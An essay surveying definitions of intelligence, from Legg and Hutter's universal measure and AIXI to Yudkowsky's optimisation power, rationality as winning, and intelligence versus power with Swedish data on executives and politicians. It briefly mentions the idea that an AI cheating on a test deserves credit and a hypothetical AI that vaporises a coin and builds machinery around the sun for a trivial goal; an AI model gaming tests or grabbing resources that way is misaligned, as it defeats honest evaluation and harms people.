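A specialist can score lower than a mediocre learner. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities K of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that scores 1 in the most complex environment and 0 in the others gets a total of 0.125. A mediocre learner that scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 gets 0.5. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue very low because it plays only chess, which has a small weight.

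Modern game-playing programs learn their skills, but they can be specialists too. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, created variations of Atari games, some of them easier than the originals. Agents trained on the originals did far worse on the easier versions, while people did not. Under the formula, each variation is a separate environment, so an agent that can play only the original gets little credit for that skill.

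Learners that can use more kinds of pattern rank higher. The simplest learner that Legg and Hutter consider keeps a table of which action has been best rewarded after each observation. It takes that action nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. A learner with a longer memory can solve an environment that rewards the agent only for alternating between "up" and "down," but this one can't because it ignores its own last action.

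Some environments also require planning. In one, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a bigger one. Climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for two cycles, but an agent that looks only one step ahead will stay at the bottom unless it climbs by accident.

The best possible agent is AIXI, a mathematical construction Hutter had worked out earlier. It starts by giving each computable environment a probability based on its weight in the formula. It updates these probabilities after each observation and takes the action with the highest expected total reward across the environments that remain possible. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculation.

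AIXI was bound to come first, because it maximises expected reward under the same weights that the formula uses, and Legg and Hutter say that they derived the formula from a ranking built around AIXI. Its first place is therefore not independent evidence that the formula measures intelligence. The results for simple learners are better evidence, because most people would rank those learners in the same order. Legg and Hutter do not know where humans would rank, but they suspect that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because the human brain is specialised for the information that human senses provide.

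### The weights decide the winner

Invented scores for the animals in Dolbear's fable show how much an animal's overall score depends on the weight given to each skill. Suppose each animal can score from 0 to 1 at running, swimming, climbing and flying. The fish scores 1 at swimming and 0 at everything else. The eagle scores 0.2 at running, 0 at swimming, 0.7 at climbing and 1 at flying. The eel scores 0.5 at all four.

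| Weights | Fish | Eagle | Eel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 on each skill | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 on swimming, 0.1 on each of the others | 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 on flying, 0.1 on each of the others | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.5 |

No animal's abilities change from row to row, yet each animal comes first once. (These scores include fins and wings, which the real formula would treat as part of the environment, but the arithmetic is the same for minds.) An animal that did at least as well as the others at everything would lead under any weights. None did, so the tester has to decide which skills matter more.

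Weighting tasks equally doesn't avoid this decision, because the tester still has to divide up the tasks. If the tester counts flapping and gliding as separate skills and the eagle scores 1 at both, it averages 0.58 over five equally weighted skills and beats the eel. Builders of AI rankings face the same problem when they combine several tests into one index. Molina notes that they have not agreed on which tasks to include or how to weight them.

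Legg and Hutter knew that conventional IQ tests have this weakness too. A test's content and the weight given to each part depend on its designers' culture and theory of intelligence. Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid this weakness by basing their weights on computation, which isn't tied to any particular culture or species.

### Choosing the reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so defining K requires choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011), a machine like the programming language Lisp makes environments built from lists short to describe, which favours agents that are good with lists. A machine like Prolog, a language based on logic, gives more weight to environments with logical rules.

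Legg and Hutter's partial answer was that one machine can run another's programs with the help of a translator program, so switching machines changes K by no more than the length of the translator. But a ten-bit change in K multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 1,024. They accepted that switching machines could change the ranking of agents, though they expected the effect to be small for simple machines and highly capable agents.

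Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that the effect can be as large as anyone likes. For any fixed routine that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, they describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the routine but gives zero reward forever once it departs from it. On some reference machines this environment has a very short program and so a very large weight. If AIXI uses one of these machines, it will stick to the routine unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Experience can't correct it, because it would have to leave the routine to find out whether the rewards really stop. This version of AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible intelligence on an ordinary machine.

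Leike and Hutter then kept AIXI the same and changed the measure. If AIXI's first action is "up," the measure can give a weight of 0.999 to an environment where "up" leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999. With a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing scores near the top. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence on this measure is "entirely subjective," and their conclusion has some authority because Hutter helped devise the measure.

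This problem is less severe for programs that only predict. A bad reference machine causes a predictor to make only up to a fixed number of extra mistakes, because the next piece of data arrives whatever it predicted. An agent that acts can make a mistake it can't recover from, or never explore in order to avoid one.

Leike and Hutter call their own rigged machines unnatural, and no sensible tester would use one, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to identify the natural machines mathematically, from how easily each machine can imitate the others, but the solution he was looking for does not exist. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that someone still has to choose the standard.

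Requiring short translators might not rule out the rigged machines anyway. Suppose a machine is rigged so that AIXI follows the routine as long as it expects the routine to earn at least a thousandth of the full reward. By Leike and Hutter's figures, that machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with at most ten extra bits. The translator in the other direction can also be fairly short if the ordinary machine and the routine are simple.

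Simplicity may also be the wrong basis for the weights. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents would beat AIXI on Earth because they start with knowledge of it. Google's driving system, for example, would be a safer driver than AIXI, though it would do worse at anything unrelated to driving. Legg and Veness consider a reference machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge would count in proportion to how often agents meet it. They think this would make the measure more realistic but much harder to build. Someone would also have to decide whose world to use, since a fish and a person meet very different challenges.

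### Tests based on the formula

The formula is also hard to apply because nobody can calculate K. To find the shortest program for an environment, you would have to try the shorter ones, but some programs run forever and there is no general method for telling which. Legg and Hutter don't think this counts against a definition. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although nobody can check for every pattern. If they defined it as one that passes a list of tests, someone could design a regular sequence that passes them all.

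Researchers have therefore built tests that approximate the ideal. Ordinary IQ tests are poorly suited to machines. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes simple algorithms, written by Sanghi and Dowe in 2003, that scored similarly to a person on IQ tests. José Hernández-Orallo's C-test keeps the letter puzzles of an IQ test but calculates how complex each one is, using a version of K that also counts running time. In one puzzle, the missing letter in a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _ is g, because the letters alternate between a series that runs backward (a, z, y, x) and one that runs forward through every other letter (a, c, e, g). People's results looked reasonable, but Legg and Hutter object that the test only asks people to spot patterns and never to act.

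To test agents that act, Legg and Veness generated random programs in BF, a language with only eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. Each bit added to a program's length halves the chance of generating it, so shorter programs appear more often and no separate weighting by length is necessary. They discarded programs that ran too long. They ran each remaining program twice, the second time with the signs of its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

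When each trial lasted 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order that Legg and Veness expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that used only each action's average reward, then three versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning, and finally MC-AIXI, a simplified AIXI that a computer can run. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly, but the order of the others stayed the same. Small changes to the machine, such as more symbols for actions and observations, gave similar results, though the agents then took longer to learn.

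This is weak evidence that sensible machines give sensible rankings. Legg and Veness tried only one basic machine, which they admit is a single data point. They also judged the test by whether it ranked the agents in the order they already believed was right. Nearly 40 percent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found that the very shortest programs produced dull environments, while many with about 30 symbols made no sense to them.

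A test for any kind of agent should be able to compare people with machines. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, set out to design a test for people, animals, robots and even extraterrestrials. They called it an anytime test because a tester can stop it at any moment, and the estimate improves the longer it runs. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, then tried a test of this general kind on people and a Q-learning program. The environments had three, six or nine states, with rewards that moved between them along a fixed path. According to Legg and Veness, the people did no better than the program.

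Q-learning is little more than a table of past results, so hardly anyone will conclude that it is as intelligent as a person. Legg and Veness attribute the result to the test environments, whose simple random structure suits algorithms better than people. They may well be right. But then an abstract test can be as unfair to people as a climbing test is to a fish, and a tester who rejects the result is relying on an idea of intelligence that didn't come from the test.

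### No free lunch

Bruce Edmonds has argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of the mathematician David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem. Roughly, no method does better than any other if you average over all possible problems and give each the same weight. For example, a program might have to predict the last digit of a four-digit string of zeros and ones after seeing the first three. There are sixteen possible strings, and every method is right for eight of them, whether it always expects the third digit to repeat, always expects it to change, or follows some other rule.

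Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to them because they don't weight environments equally. They are right, but their answer makes the weights even more important. If every method does equally well under equal weights, a learner can beat a random agent only because the weights favour environments with patterns it can learn. The best defence of that choice is that the world agents live in has many simple patterns. This supports favouring patterns in general, but it doesn't determine how much more a list puzzle should count than a logic puzzle.

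AIXI's supporters also cannot avoid the choice of weights by citing Hutter's proof that any agent that beats AIXI in one environment must do worse than AIXI in another. Leike and Hutter showed that the same is true of every agent, however stupid. Wherever a rival would act differently from the stupid agent, some environment gives full reward for the stupid agent's choice and none for the rival's.

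### Goals as rewards

The formula also assumes that an agent's goals can take the form of rewards. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because many agents don't understand language. A trainer can't explain a trick to a dog, but can give it a treat each time it gets closer to doing the trick. In a narrow sense the dog's only goal is to get treats, but the trainer can use them to teach it many different tricks. The drawback is that a low score could mean either that the agent couldn't do the task or that it never worked out what the task was.

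Legg and Veness think that practically any problem fits this framework, from winning at chess to writing a prizewinning novel. That is plausible for goals that consist of reaching some result, but not for every goal. Suppose an official wants to choose a lottery winner fairly. A reward can depend only on what happens, such as which ticket wins. The expected reward from a random draw is an average of the rewards for the tickets, so it can never be higher than the reward for always picking the ticket with the highest reward. Exceptions like this matter little for a measure that already covers infinitely many other goals.

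A more serious question is whose goals the rewards represent. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) concede that reward is an interpretation of the world, much as pain is for a person who touches something hot. But if the agent controlled its own reward, it could give itself the maximum all the time, and its score would mean nothing. They say the most accurate model would have a separate goal system that judges the state of the world and rewards the agent, but for simplicity they make this system part of the environment.

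As a result, the tester always sets the goals. A cat that knows how to earn a treat but would rather sleep gets a low score, even though it achieves its own goal. Sternberg's "successful intelligence," one of the ten definitions Legg and Hutter started from, instead lets people choose their own goals.

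## Is intelligence the ability to win?

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the tester chooses the goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of AI, proposed a measure that uses the agent's own goals instead. It depends on whether the agent gets the outcomes it prefers and how unlikely those outcomes would have been without the agent. A cat that would rather sleep than earn a treat therefore doesn't score lower for sleeping.

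### Steering events

In *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), Yudkowsky starts with the human brain, three pounds of wet, greyish tissue that doesn't look dangerous. Five million years ago, the dominant predators had teeth, claws and strong muscles, and their prey had shells, horns and venom. Our ancestors had none of these, and anyone comparing only bodies would have ranked them near the bottom, yet their descendants built nuclear weapons. This example is about a species whose members built on each other's work for thousands of generations, so it doesn't show how to compare two individuals.

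Yudkowsky thinks of an individual's intelligence as steering. If a friend drives you to the airport in a city you don't know, you can predict that you will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. You need to know where she wants to go and that she drives competently, but not how her brain plans a route.

A large impact doesn't make something intelligent. An asteroid could do far more damage than a tiger, but it won't correct its course if somebody nudges it away. A tiger adjusts to what you do, following you when you dodge and waiting under the tree when you climb. But it can only adjust within the kind of life it evolved for, so it will eat poisoned meat.

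This view is attractive because it ignores how a system works. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) points out that we usually care whether an AI performs well enough to replace human workers or to improve itself, not whether it does so by brute-force calculation. The same measure could cover insects, people and machines. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky compares the IQ test to an imaginary "Fly-Q" test for aircraft, based on the average pigeon and including measures of wingspan. The Wright brothers would have learned little from it, because they needed to know about lift.

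He also wants to give credit for creative shortcuts. Lifting the opponent's queen off the board breaks the rules of chess, but most real problems have no rule against such moves. By the same reasoning, an AI that cheats on a test would deserve some credit.

### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky put a number on steering in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). To calculate an agent's optimisation power, rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences. Then work out what share of them is at least as good as the one it brought about, and count how many times you would have to halve the whole to get down to that share. The count is the score in bits:

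Optimisation power = log₂(1 ÷ share of outcomes at least as good)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the agent gets its fourth best. Four outcomes, counting the one it got, are at least that good, which is 1/256 of the total. Since 256 is 2 to the eighth power, the agent scores 8 bits. The best outcome would score 10 bits, the 512th best 1 bit, and the worst 0 bits.

A logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky notes that you would need to randomly shuffle the letters in a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

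The calculation needs only a ranking of outcomes, not a figure for how much the agent likes each one. Such figures have no fixed zero or unit, because the agent would make the same choices if you multiplied them all by five or added three to each. Comparing one agent's 40 with another's 60 is therefore like comparing two temperatures without knowing which scale each uses. The share of outcomes at least as good as the actual result means the same thing for both agents.

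### Breadth and cost

Yudkowsky does not equate intelligence with a high score in one domain, because that standard would make Deep Blue a genius. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job. A person who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. This breadth comes in degrees. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that people can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs, although they can learn far more things than Deep Blue could.

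Evolution would rank high if intelligence were measured by breadth alone, since it produced both the bee and the beaver. But evolution works by running vast numbers of real experiments. Yudkowsky thinks human engineers would do overwhelmingly better with the same 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments. He therefore proposes dividing optimisation power by the resources used, including time, computing power, tools and money. He gives the same answer to the objection that people with wealth or inherited office also get unlikely outcomes.

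He calls the result "efficient cross-domain optimization," and Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) adopted much the same definition. MIRI defends it by arguing that if two agents are equally good at getting their way, the one that needs far fewer resources seems more intelligent.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense. One of Yudkowsky's examples helps to show why. One mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing steps, and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, so their ratios are equal. If each step could have tested one random outcome, a trillion steps would typically have found an outcome worth about 40 bits, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. Two trillion steps would have added only one more bit, so the first mind did no better than guessing, while the second did about 39 bits better.

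Yudkowsky admitted that the division was "handwaving." He suggested he might have to settle for ranking minds that use the same resources, which would leave many pairs unranked. Hanson preferred what economists call a production function, which describes how output on a task changes with each input. Yudkowsky replied that economists can use market prices to value inputs and outputs, but nobody has such prices for the inside of an unfamiliar mind.

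Efficiency may not be what people mean by intelligence, as Legg and Hutter's example of the rat with human abilities suggests. Measuring bits per second doesn't help either, because the score would then be proportional to clock speed, as a commenter on a 2012 rerun of Yudkowsky's post observed, and a desk calculator doesn't become intelligent when you run it a billion times faster.

### Lucky wins

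A lottery winner who beat odds of one in 14 million scores about 24 bits for that draw, three times as many as the agent that got its fourth-best outcome, but nobody would infer from this that she is clever.

Repeated trials usually distinguish skill from luck. With 1,024 outcomes, an agent that acts at random will land in its top four about once in 256 tries, but three times in a row only about once in 17 million. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* therefore proposed using an agent's expected score, as Legg and Hutter do, instead of its score on one occasion. The random agent averages about 1.4 bits, so an agent that keeps scoring 8 is clearly steering the outcome. The lottery player's average is close to zero because she scores nothing on every losing draw.

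However, nobody can rerun a war or a career. The best reply for such cases is to judge the decision by its chances of success at the time. In the discussion of *Rationality is Systematized Winning*, a commenter on LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded, quotes a definition of a rational agent as one that maximises its expected performance, given what it knows. By that definition, a general with an excellent plan still deserves credit even if a freak storm sinks his fleet.

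That seems right, but it means the word "win" adds little to the definition. Saying that the plan had a 90 percent chance requires considering how it would have turned out in other circumstances. The ability to win then means the ability to win across many possible circumstances, which is close to the goal-achievement definition.

### Goals that are too easy or too fussy

If winning means getting what you want, an agent that is content with anything wins every time. Optimisation power rightly gives this agent a score of zero, because when all 1,024 outcomes tie, the share of outcomes at least as good as the actual one is 1.

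An agent with modest goals can't score highly, however capable it is. One reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. It vaporises the coin, then builds a shell of machinery around the sun to power its search for any sign that the coin survived. About half of the possible outcomes would have met its goal, so the AI scores about one bit.

Goals that very few outcomes satisfy cause the opposite problem. Another reader compared two tasks that each require a string of ten million zeros and ones. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may be the same. Only two strings qualify, so a program that alternates 0 and 1 scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must encode a pleasant song. This is much harder, but success scores fewer bits because far more strings qualify.

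Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people spot the pattern at once. An agent that tried strings blindly, learning only whether each was right or wrong, would find it harder than the song. He thinks impressiveness is a more complicated concept, which we should define in terms of optimisation power. But someone who asks which of two agents is cleverer usually wants to know how much thought their problems took, and the number of bits measures only how rare the solutions are.

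The most promising fix is to ask how an agent would do if it had other goals. MIRI's 2013 post suggests averaging optimisation power over a standard range of preferences and environments. The AI with the coin could then show what it can do. But the fix works only for agents that can take on new goals. Somebody also has to choose the standard range, so the measure again faces the problem of weights and needs a tester, which Yudkowsky's measure seemed to have made unnecessary.

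### Working out what an agent wants

Choosing the goal afterwards can make any accident look like a success. If you flip a coin 30 times and then suppose that some mind wanted exactly that sequence, the mind would score 30 bits.

Yudkowsky answers that a claim about an agent's goals must save more bits in predicting outcomes than it takes to state. Picking out one sequence of coin flips from the 2³⁰ possible ones takes 30 bits and saves 30 bits in predicting the flips, so the claim gains nothing. "She wants to win at chess" is short, and it helps to predict the results of hundreds of games. Even a claim that passes this test is unnecessary if a simpler one predicts the outcomes as well. For example, if a coin always lands heads, we can say so without adding that it wants to.

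Describing a process by its goal is most useful when we can predict where it will end up but not the steps it will take, as with your friend's drive to the airport. We can test such a description by closing a road. If your friend finds another route, that supports the theory that she is heading for the airport over the theory that she always turns left at the bank.

An agent's goals are hard to separate from its skill. A father who loses every chess game against his daughter may be a weak player who wants to win or a strong one who wants her to win. In a similar example from Yudkowsky, a machine mind that would rather have two units of processing power than one unit of memory may be balancing the two cleverly or using its processors badly.

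More observation helps in both cases. We could watch the father play strangers for money. Yudkowsky would also start by giving complicated goals a low probability. This works for people and familiar animals, because we already have a good idea of what they want. It would work less well for a mind very unlike ours, which is where we most need a definition that isn't based on people.

### Which outcomes count?

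The score also depends on how the tester lists the outcomes. In the worked example, 1,020 outcomes were worse than the one the agent got. Suppose the tester splits each of these into two versions that differ only in the weather. There are now 2,044 outcomes, the agent's share is 4/2,044, or 1/511, and its score rises from 8 bits to almost 9, though the agent has done nothing different.

Weighting outcomes by their probability fixes this, and Yudkowsky's definition allows for it. Splitting an outcome in two then splits its probability as well, so the score stays at 8. The weights should be the probabilities the outcomes would have had without steering, and these are often unclear. Dolbear's eagle flew to the treetop. Without steering, it might have sat on the ground or flapped about at random. Random flapping might occasionally have taken it to the top, but sitting never would, so the flight's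 score depends on which of these we compare it with.

Some lists also have no natural end. Someone looking for a short program that prints the human genome would try the shortest programs first, so raising the maximum length from one gigabyte to ten makes the search no harder. But if every program counts equally, the longer list adds about 72 billion bits to the score for the same answer. One reader suggested giving more weight to simple possibilities, as Legg and Hutter do. That would remove most of the effect, but it would require choosing a reference machine.

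People who define intelligence as power over the outcomes that matter must also specify who those outcomes matter to. Yudkowsky uses the agent's own preferences. When someone flips a switch that will save the world, their brain also gives off a little waste heat, which we ignore because we don't care about it. The 2013 post suggests leaning towards human concerns, so that skill at science would count for more than skill at abstract painting. That is sensible for an employer or a government judging what an AI could do. But as a general definition of intelligence, it would give fish low scores partly because people don't care much about what fish want.

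### Intelligence or rationality?

Yudkowsky's best-known slogan about winning, written in April 2009, is that rationality is "systematized winning." The word "systematized" excludes people who win by luck, such as lottery winners. According to LessWrong's summary of the idea that rationalists should win, it is not rational to cling to a cherished way of thinking that systematically gives worse results than an alternative.

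Rationality in this sense means making good use of whatever abilities and information you have. A brilliant physicist acts irrationally if she puts her savings into a scheme she never checked, while a mediocre chess player acts rationally if he refuses to bet on himself against a grandmaster. Winning depends on both intelligence and rationality, so we can't tell from a record of wins which of them an agent has.

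The psychologist Keith Stanovich has spent much of his career measuring how closely intelligence and rationality are related. In 2008 he and Richard West reported seven studies in which many well-known biases had little or no correlation with cognitive ability, which they judged mainly from students' SAT scores. In one experiment, American students read about a German car that was eight times as likely as an ordinary family car to kill the people in another car in a crash. About 78 percent thought the United States should ban it from the streets. When other students read that the car was American, only about 51 percent thought Germany should ban it. Students with higher SAT scores favoured their own country about as much as those with lower scores did.

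Cognitive ability did help people avoid some other errors, such as accepting a bad argument because its conclusion sounds true. Stanovich and West propose that ability helps once people notice that a problem calls for careful thought. Each student saw only one version of the car question, so nothing prompted them to check whether they were being fair.

Results for single biases probably understate the connection, though. One question about cars measures a person's rationality only roughly, and students at one university have fairly similar SAT scores, which lowers any correlation with those scores. In 2016, Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published a long test of rational thinking that combined many tasks. Total scores correlated with cognitive ability at about 0.7, nearly as high as the 0.72 correlation between the verbal and mathematics halves of the SAT. Intelligence still leaves about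 half of the variation in rationality unexplained, so the two are different, though they usually go together.

Winning therefore describes rationality better than it describes intelligence, but Jesse Clifton and a co-author, who both work on AI safety, argue that it gives very little guidance about which norms of rationality to follow. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory, illustrates their point. An excellent predictor lets you take either a closed box alone or both that box and a clear one holding $1,000. It has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the clear one. People who take just the closed box nearly always leave with $1 million. Their opponents answer that the money is already in place, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than you would otherwise have had. Both camps want to win, but they disagree about whether to compare your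 result with that of people who chose differently or with what you would have got from the same boxes had you chosen differently.

### Why don't rationalists win more?

The slogan also led critics to ask why LessWrong's members aren't visibly richer or more successful than other people if they have studied systematic winning for years.

*Rationality and Winning*, a post on the forum, rejects the premise. Its author complains that a reader wrongly took him to accept "life success" as an important measure of rationality, and he blames the slogan for the confusion. Success also depends on where people start and what they want, and someone who wanted to understand physics hasn't failed just because they are poor.

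Others on the forum think the comparison sets too high a bar. A person who gets a degree, takes a well-paid job and raises a family by following society's expectations is already doing very well by historical standards. Conventional advice is a tested system for winning, so a new method has to beat it before anyone notices a difference.

A harsher explanation is that the methods don't work. One critic argued that LessWrong teaches an idealised model of reasoning and pays too little attention to how much computation different methods need, or to how others might manipulate someone who follows them. The critic assumed by default that most of the teaching does not make people with limited minds more effective.

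In *Whining-Based Communities*, Yudkowsky asks what good it does when people who have failed tell each other that they did everything right and deserved better. He thinks they should adapt to the situation at once and then win.

The excuses may still be true. People who join such a forum differ from those who don't, so a fair test would take a group of similar people, teach the methods to some of them, and follow everyone for years. If the trained people did no better by their own goals, supporters of the slogan would have to conclude that the methods were not rational, because their definition excludes any method that systematically loses to an alternative.

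## Does the goal-achievement definition confuse intelligence with power?

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, the people in history who achieved theirs most successfully should be the most intelligent, and many of them were dictators. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Joseph Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

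### Where a ruler's power comes from

Patel grants that such leaders are competent and clever. But he thinks their power comes mostly from having enough authority and trust to get many people to work with them. Trump's authority comes from the American government, which hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. Patel suspects that games mislead us about this, because games like Go isolate and reward strategic reasoning. The better strategist usually wins at Go because both players start with an empty board, while people in real life start from very unequal positions.

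His opposite example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Britain had many people like him, and Patel thinks they helped it build an empire, so a society can gain power from intelligence that does little for the intelligent person. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals but strongly with success among countries. The claim about countries is hard to interpret, because rich countries can pay for the schools and health care that raise test scores.

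The Stalin example depends on what "a wide range" covers. Stalin could get dams built, books banned and rivals shot, so he achieved goals in many domains. But he did this in one environment, where people obeyed him. As an exile in Siberia before the revolution, he had the same brain but could command almost nobody. Under the goal-achievement definition, intelligence depends on how an agent would do across many environments, including those where it holds no office, and Stalin's career is little evidence of how he would do in most of them.

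So the example doesn't refute the definition, but Patel is right that a common way of using it confuses intelligence with power. Someone who infers intelligence from a record of success will attribute the army's success to the ruler's intelligence.

### One tool among many

The philosopher Magnus Vinding made a similar argument in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* (2017), when answering the claim that intelligence is our only advantage over lions. He pointed out that a competent head without arms or legs could only think of the tools it would have liked to have. He attributed people's advantage to upright walking, skilled hands, vocal cords and a brain that can acquire culture, which they used to build better tools over time. Vinding therefore distinguishes cognitive ability from the ability to achieve goals, treating the first as one of many tools that make up the second.

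He accepts that IQ differences matter and that IQ predicts a lot. He compares IQ to a country's GDP, a single informative number that depends on many things. He thinks global GDP is a better guide than IQ to what a randomly chosen person can achieve. This is plausible if we compare people from different centuries, since an ordinary traveller today can cross an ocean in a day, which no genius could do in 1700.

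Vinding also doubts that a mind suited to mathematics is suited to ruling. John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, reportedly said that if you proposed bombing an enemy tomorrow, he would ask why not today. Vinding thinks putting him in charge would be a poor way to achieve world domination, and that anyone looking for a brain good at gaining power should study Putin's or Trump's. One reported remark is weak evidence, though. It shows that von Neumann favoured a reckless policy, but not how well he would have done at winning elections or outmanoeuvring rivals.

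The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that intelligence is poorly defined, especially across species, and that to understand AI's effects, we should instead discuss power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. Ancient people had much the same bodies and brains as we do, so our far greater power must come from knowledge and technology.

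This change of subject is useful for a government because officials can deny an AI system access to bank accounts or weapons without first settling whether it is intelligent. But Narayanan and Kapoor still need a word for what a system could do with the access it gets, and they use "capability". Two systems with the same access can differ greatly in capability, and someone still has to measure the difference.

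### How clever are powerful people?

Patel guesses that extreme power may correlate even less with skill at abstract thinking than with height. Sweden has good data on this because its military used to test nearly every man at about age 18. In *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the results for 1.3 million men with their later careers. About 26,000 became chief executives, including 148 who ran companies with over $1.3 billion in assets.

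The chief executives of large companies scored about one standard deviation above the average man on the cognitive test. They were also 4.4 centimetres taller, which is about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The median chief executive scored higher than 83 percent of men in cognitive ability and was taller than 74 percent. Patel's guess is therefore wrong for company bosses, though height matters more than one might expect. Adams and colleagues estimated that an extra centimetre of height counted as much as about 0.9 IQ points towards becoming chief executive of any company.

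Some of the apparent effect of height also comes from ability. A working paper on Swedish men, whose abstract appears in Bakadesuyo's *Are tall men more likely to be leaders because of height bias* (2010), linked ten extra centimetres of height to a 2.2 percentage point higher chance of being a manager. At least half of that link arose because taller men tended to score better on cognitive and noncognitive tests.

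The best predictor was noncognitive ability, which psychologists rated after interviewing each conscript about traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The median large-company chief executive scored higher than 92 percent of men on this rating. In a combined score for predicting who becomes a chief executive, noncognitive ability has a weight of 58 percent, compared with 31 percent for cognitive ability and 12 percent for height.

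Even combined, the three traits left most of the outcome unexplained. More than 60,000 men had a better mix of them than the median large-company chief executive. Adams and colleagues doubt that most of these men didn't want the job, because men with such traits in lower management outnumbered large-company chief executives by more than 100 to one. Work experience, connections and luck may account for much of the rest.

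Inheritance is a purer case of power that comes from position. Heirs who ran family companies scored about 0.3 standard deviations above the average man on the cognitive test, while chief executives of companies not controlled by a family scored about 0.6 above. Part of that gap arises because family companies tend to be smaller, but Adams and colleagues found a similar pattern after adjusting for size.

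Politicians score much like company bosses. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) used the same military tests in *Who Becomes a Politician?* and found that Swedish mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the population in cognitive ability, and members of parliament about 0.84. Elected local politicians also outscored their own brothers, by about 70 percent as much as they outscored the population, so a privileged family can't explain most of their lead.

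Dal Bó and colleagues also compared politicians with other professions, using a somewhat different sample. Both scores run from 1 to 9, with population averages a little above 5.

| Group | Observations | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 247 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 320 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 1,470 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Academic economists | 248 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
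| Doctors | 29,514 | 7.4 | 6.5 |

The economists fit Vinding's picture, because they scored higher than the politicians on the cognitive test and lower on leadership. The doctors fit it less well, because they had by far the highest cognitive scores and nearly matched members of parliament in leadership, yet worked in medicine rather than politics. The leadership score is also not fully independent of the cognitive one, because the psychologist saw the cognitive result before the interview.

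Ability and power don't always rise together either. Dal Bó and colleagues report that Swedes commonly regard mayors as more influential than ordinary members of parliament, but the mayors scored lower on both tests.

Money also lets a person bring about a wider range of outcomes. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, Jay Zagorsky followed 7,403 Americans for 25 years and found a correlation of 0.30 between their intelligence scores and their later incomes, which accounts for 9 percent of the variation in income. Intelligence scores predict education much better. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2007) pooled studies that tracked people over time, and a table in Strenze (2015) gives the correlation with education as 0.56, based on 59 samples and 84,828 people.

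It is unclear whether the link with income holds at the very top. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) found that among about 59,000 Swedish men, average cognitive ability stopped rising at wages of around €60,000 a year. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. According to Fortune (2023), the researchers concluded that family resources or luck probably explain extreme success better than ability does.

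Finnish data don't show this plateau. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) ran a similar analysis on Finnish conscripts and found that average ability rose faster near the top of the earnings distribution. Men in the top 1 percent of earners had an average score at the 80th percentile, 12 percentile points above men at about the 90th percentile of earnings. Terviö labelled the draft very preliminary and could not explain why the Finnish and Swedish results differ, although the Finnish figures include business income and the Swedish ones cover only wages.

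None of these people had anything like Stalin's power, so Patel could still be right about the most extreme cases. There are too few dictators to test his claim properly, and most of them never took an IQ test at 18.

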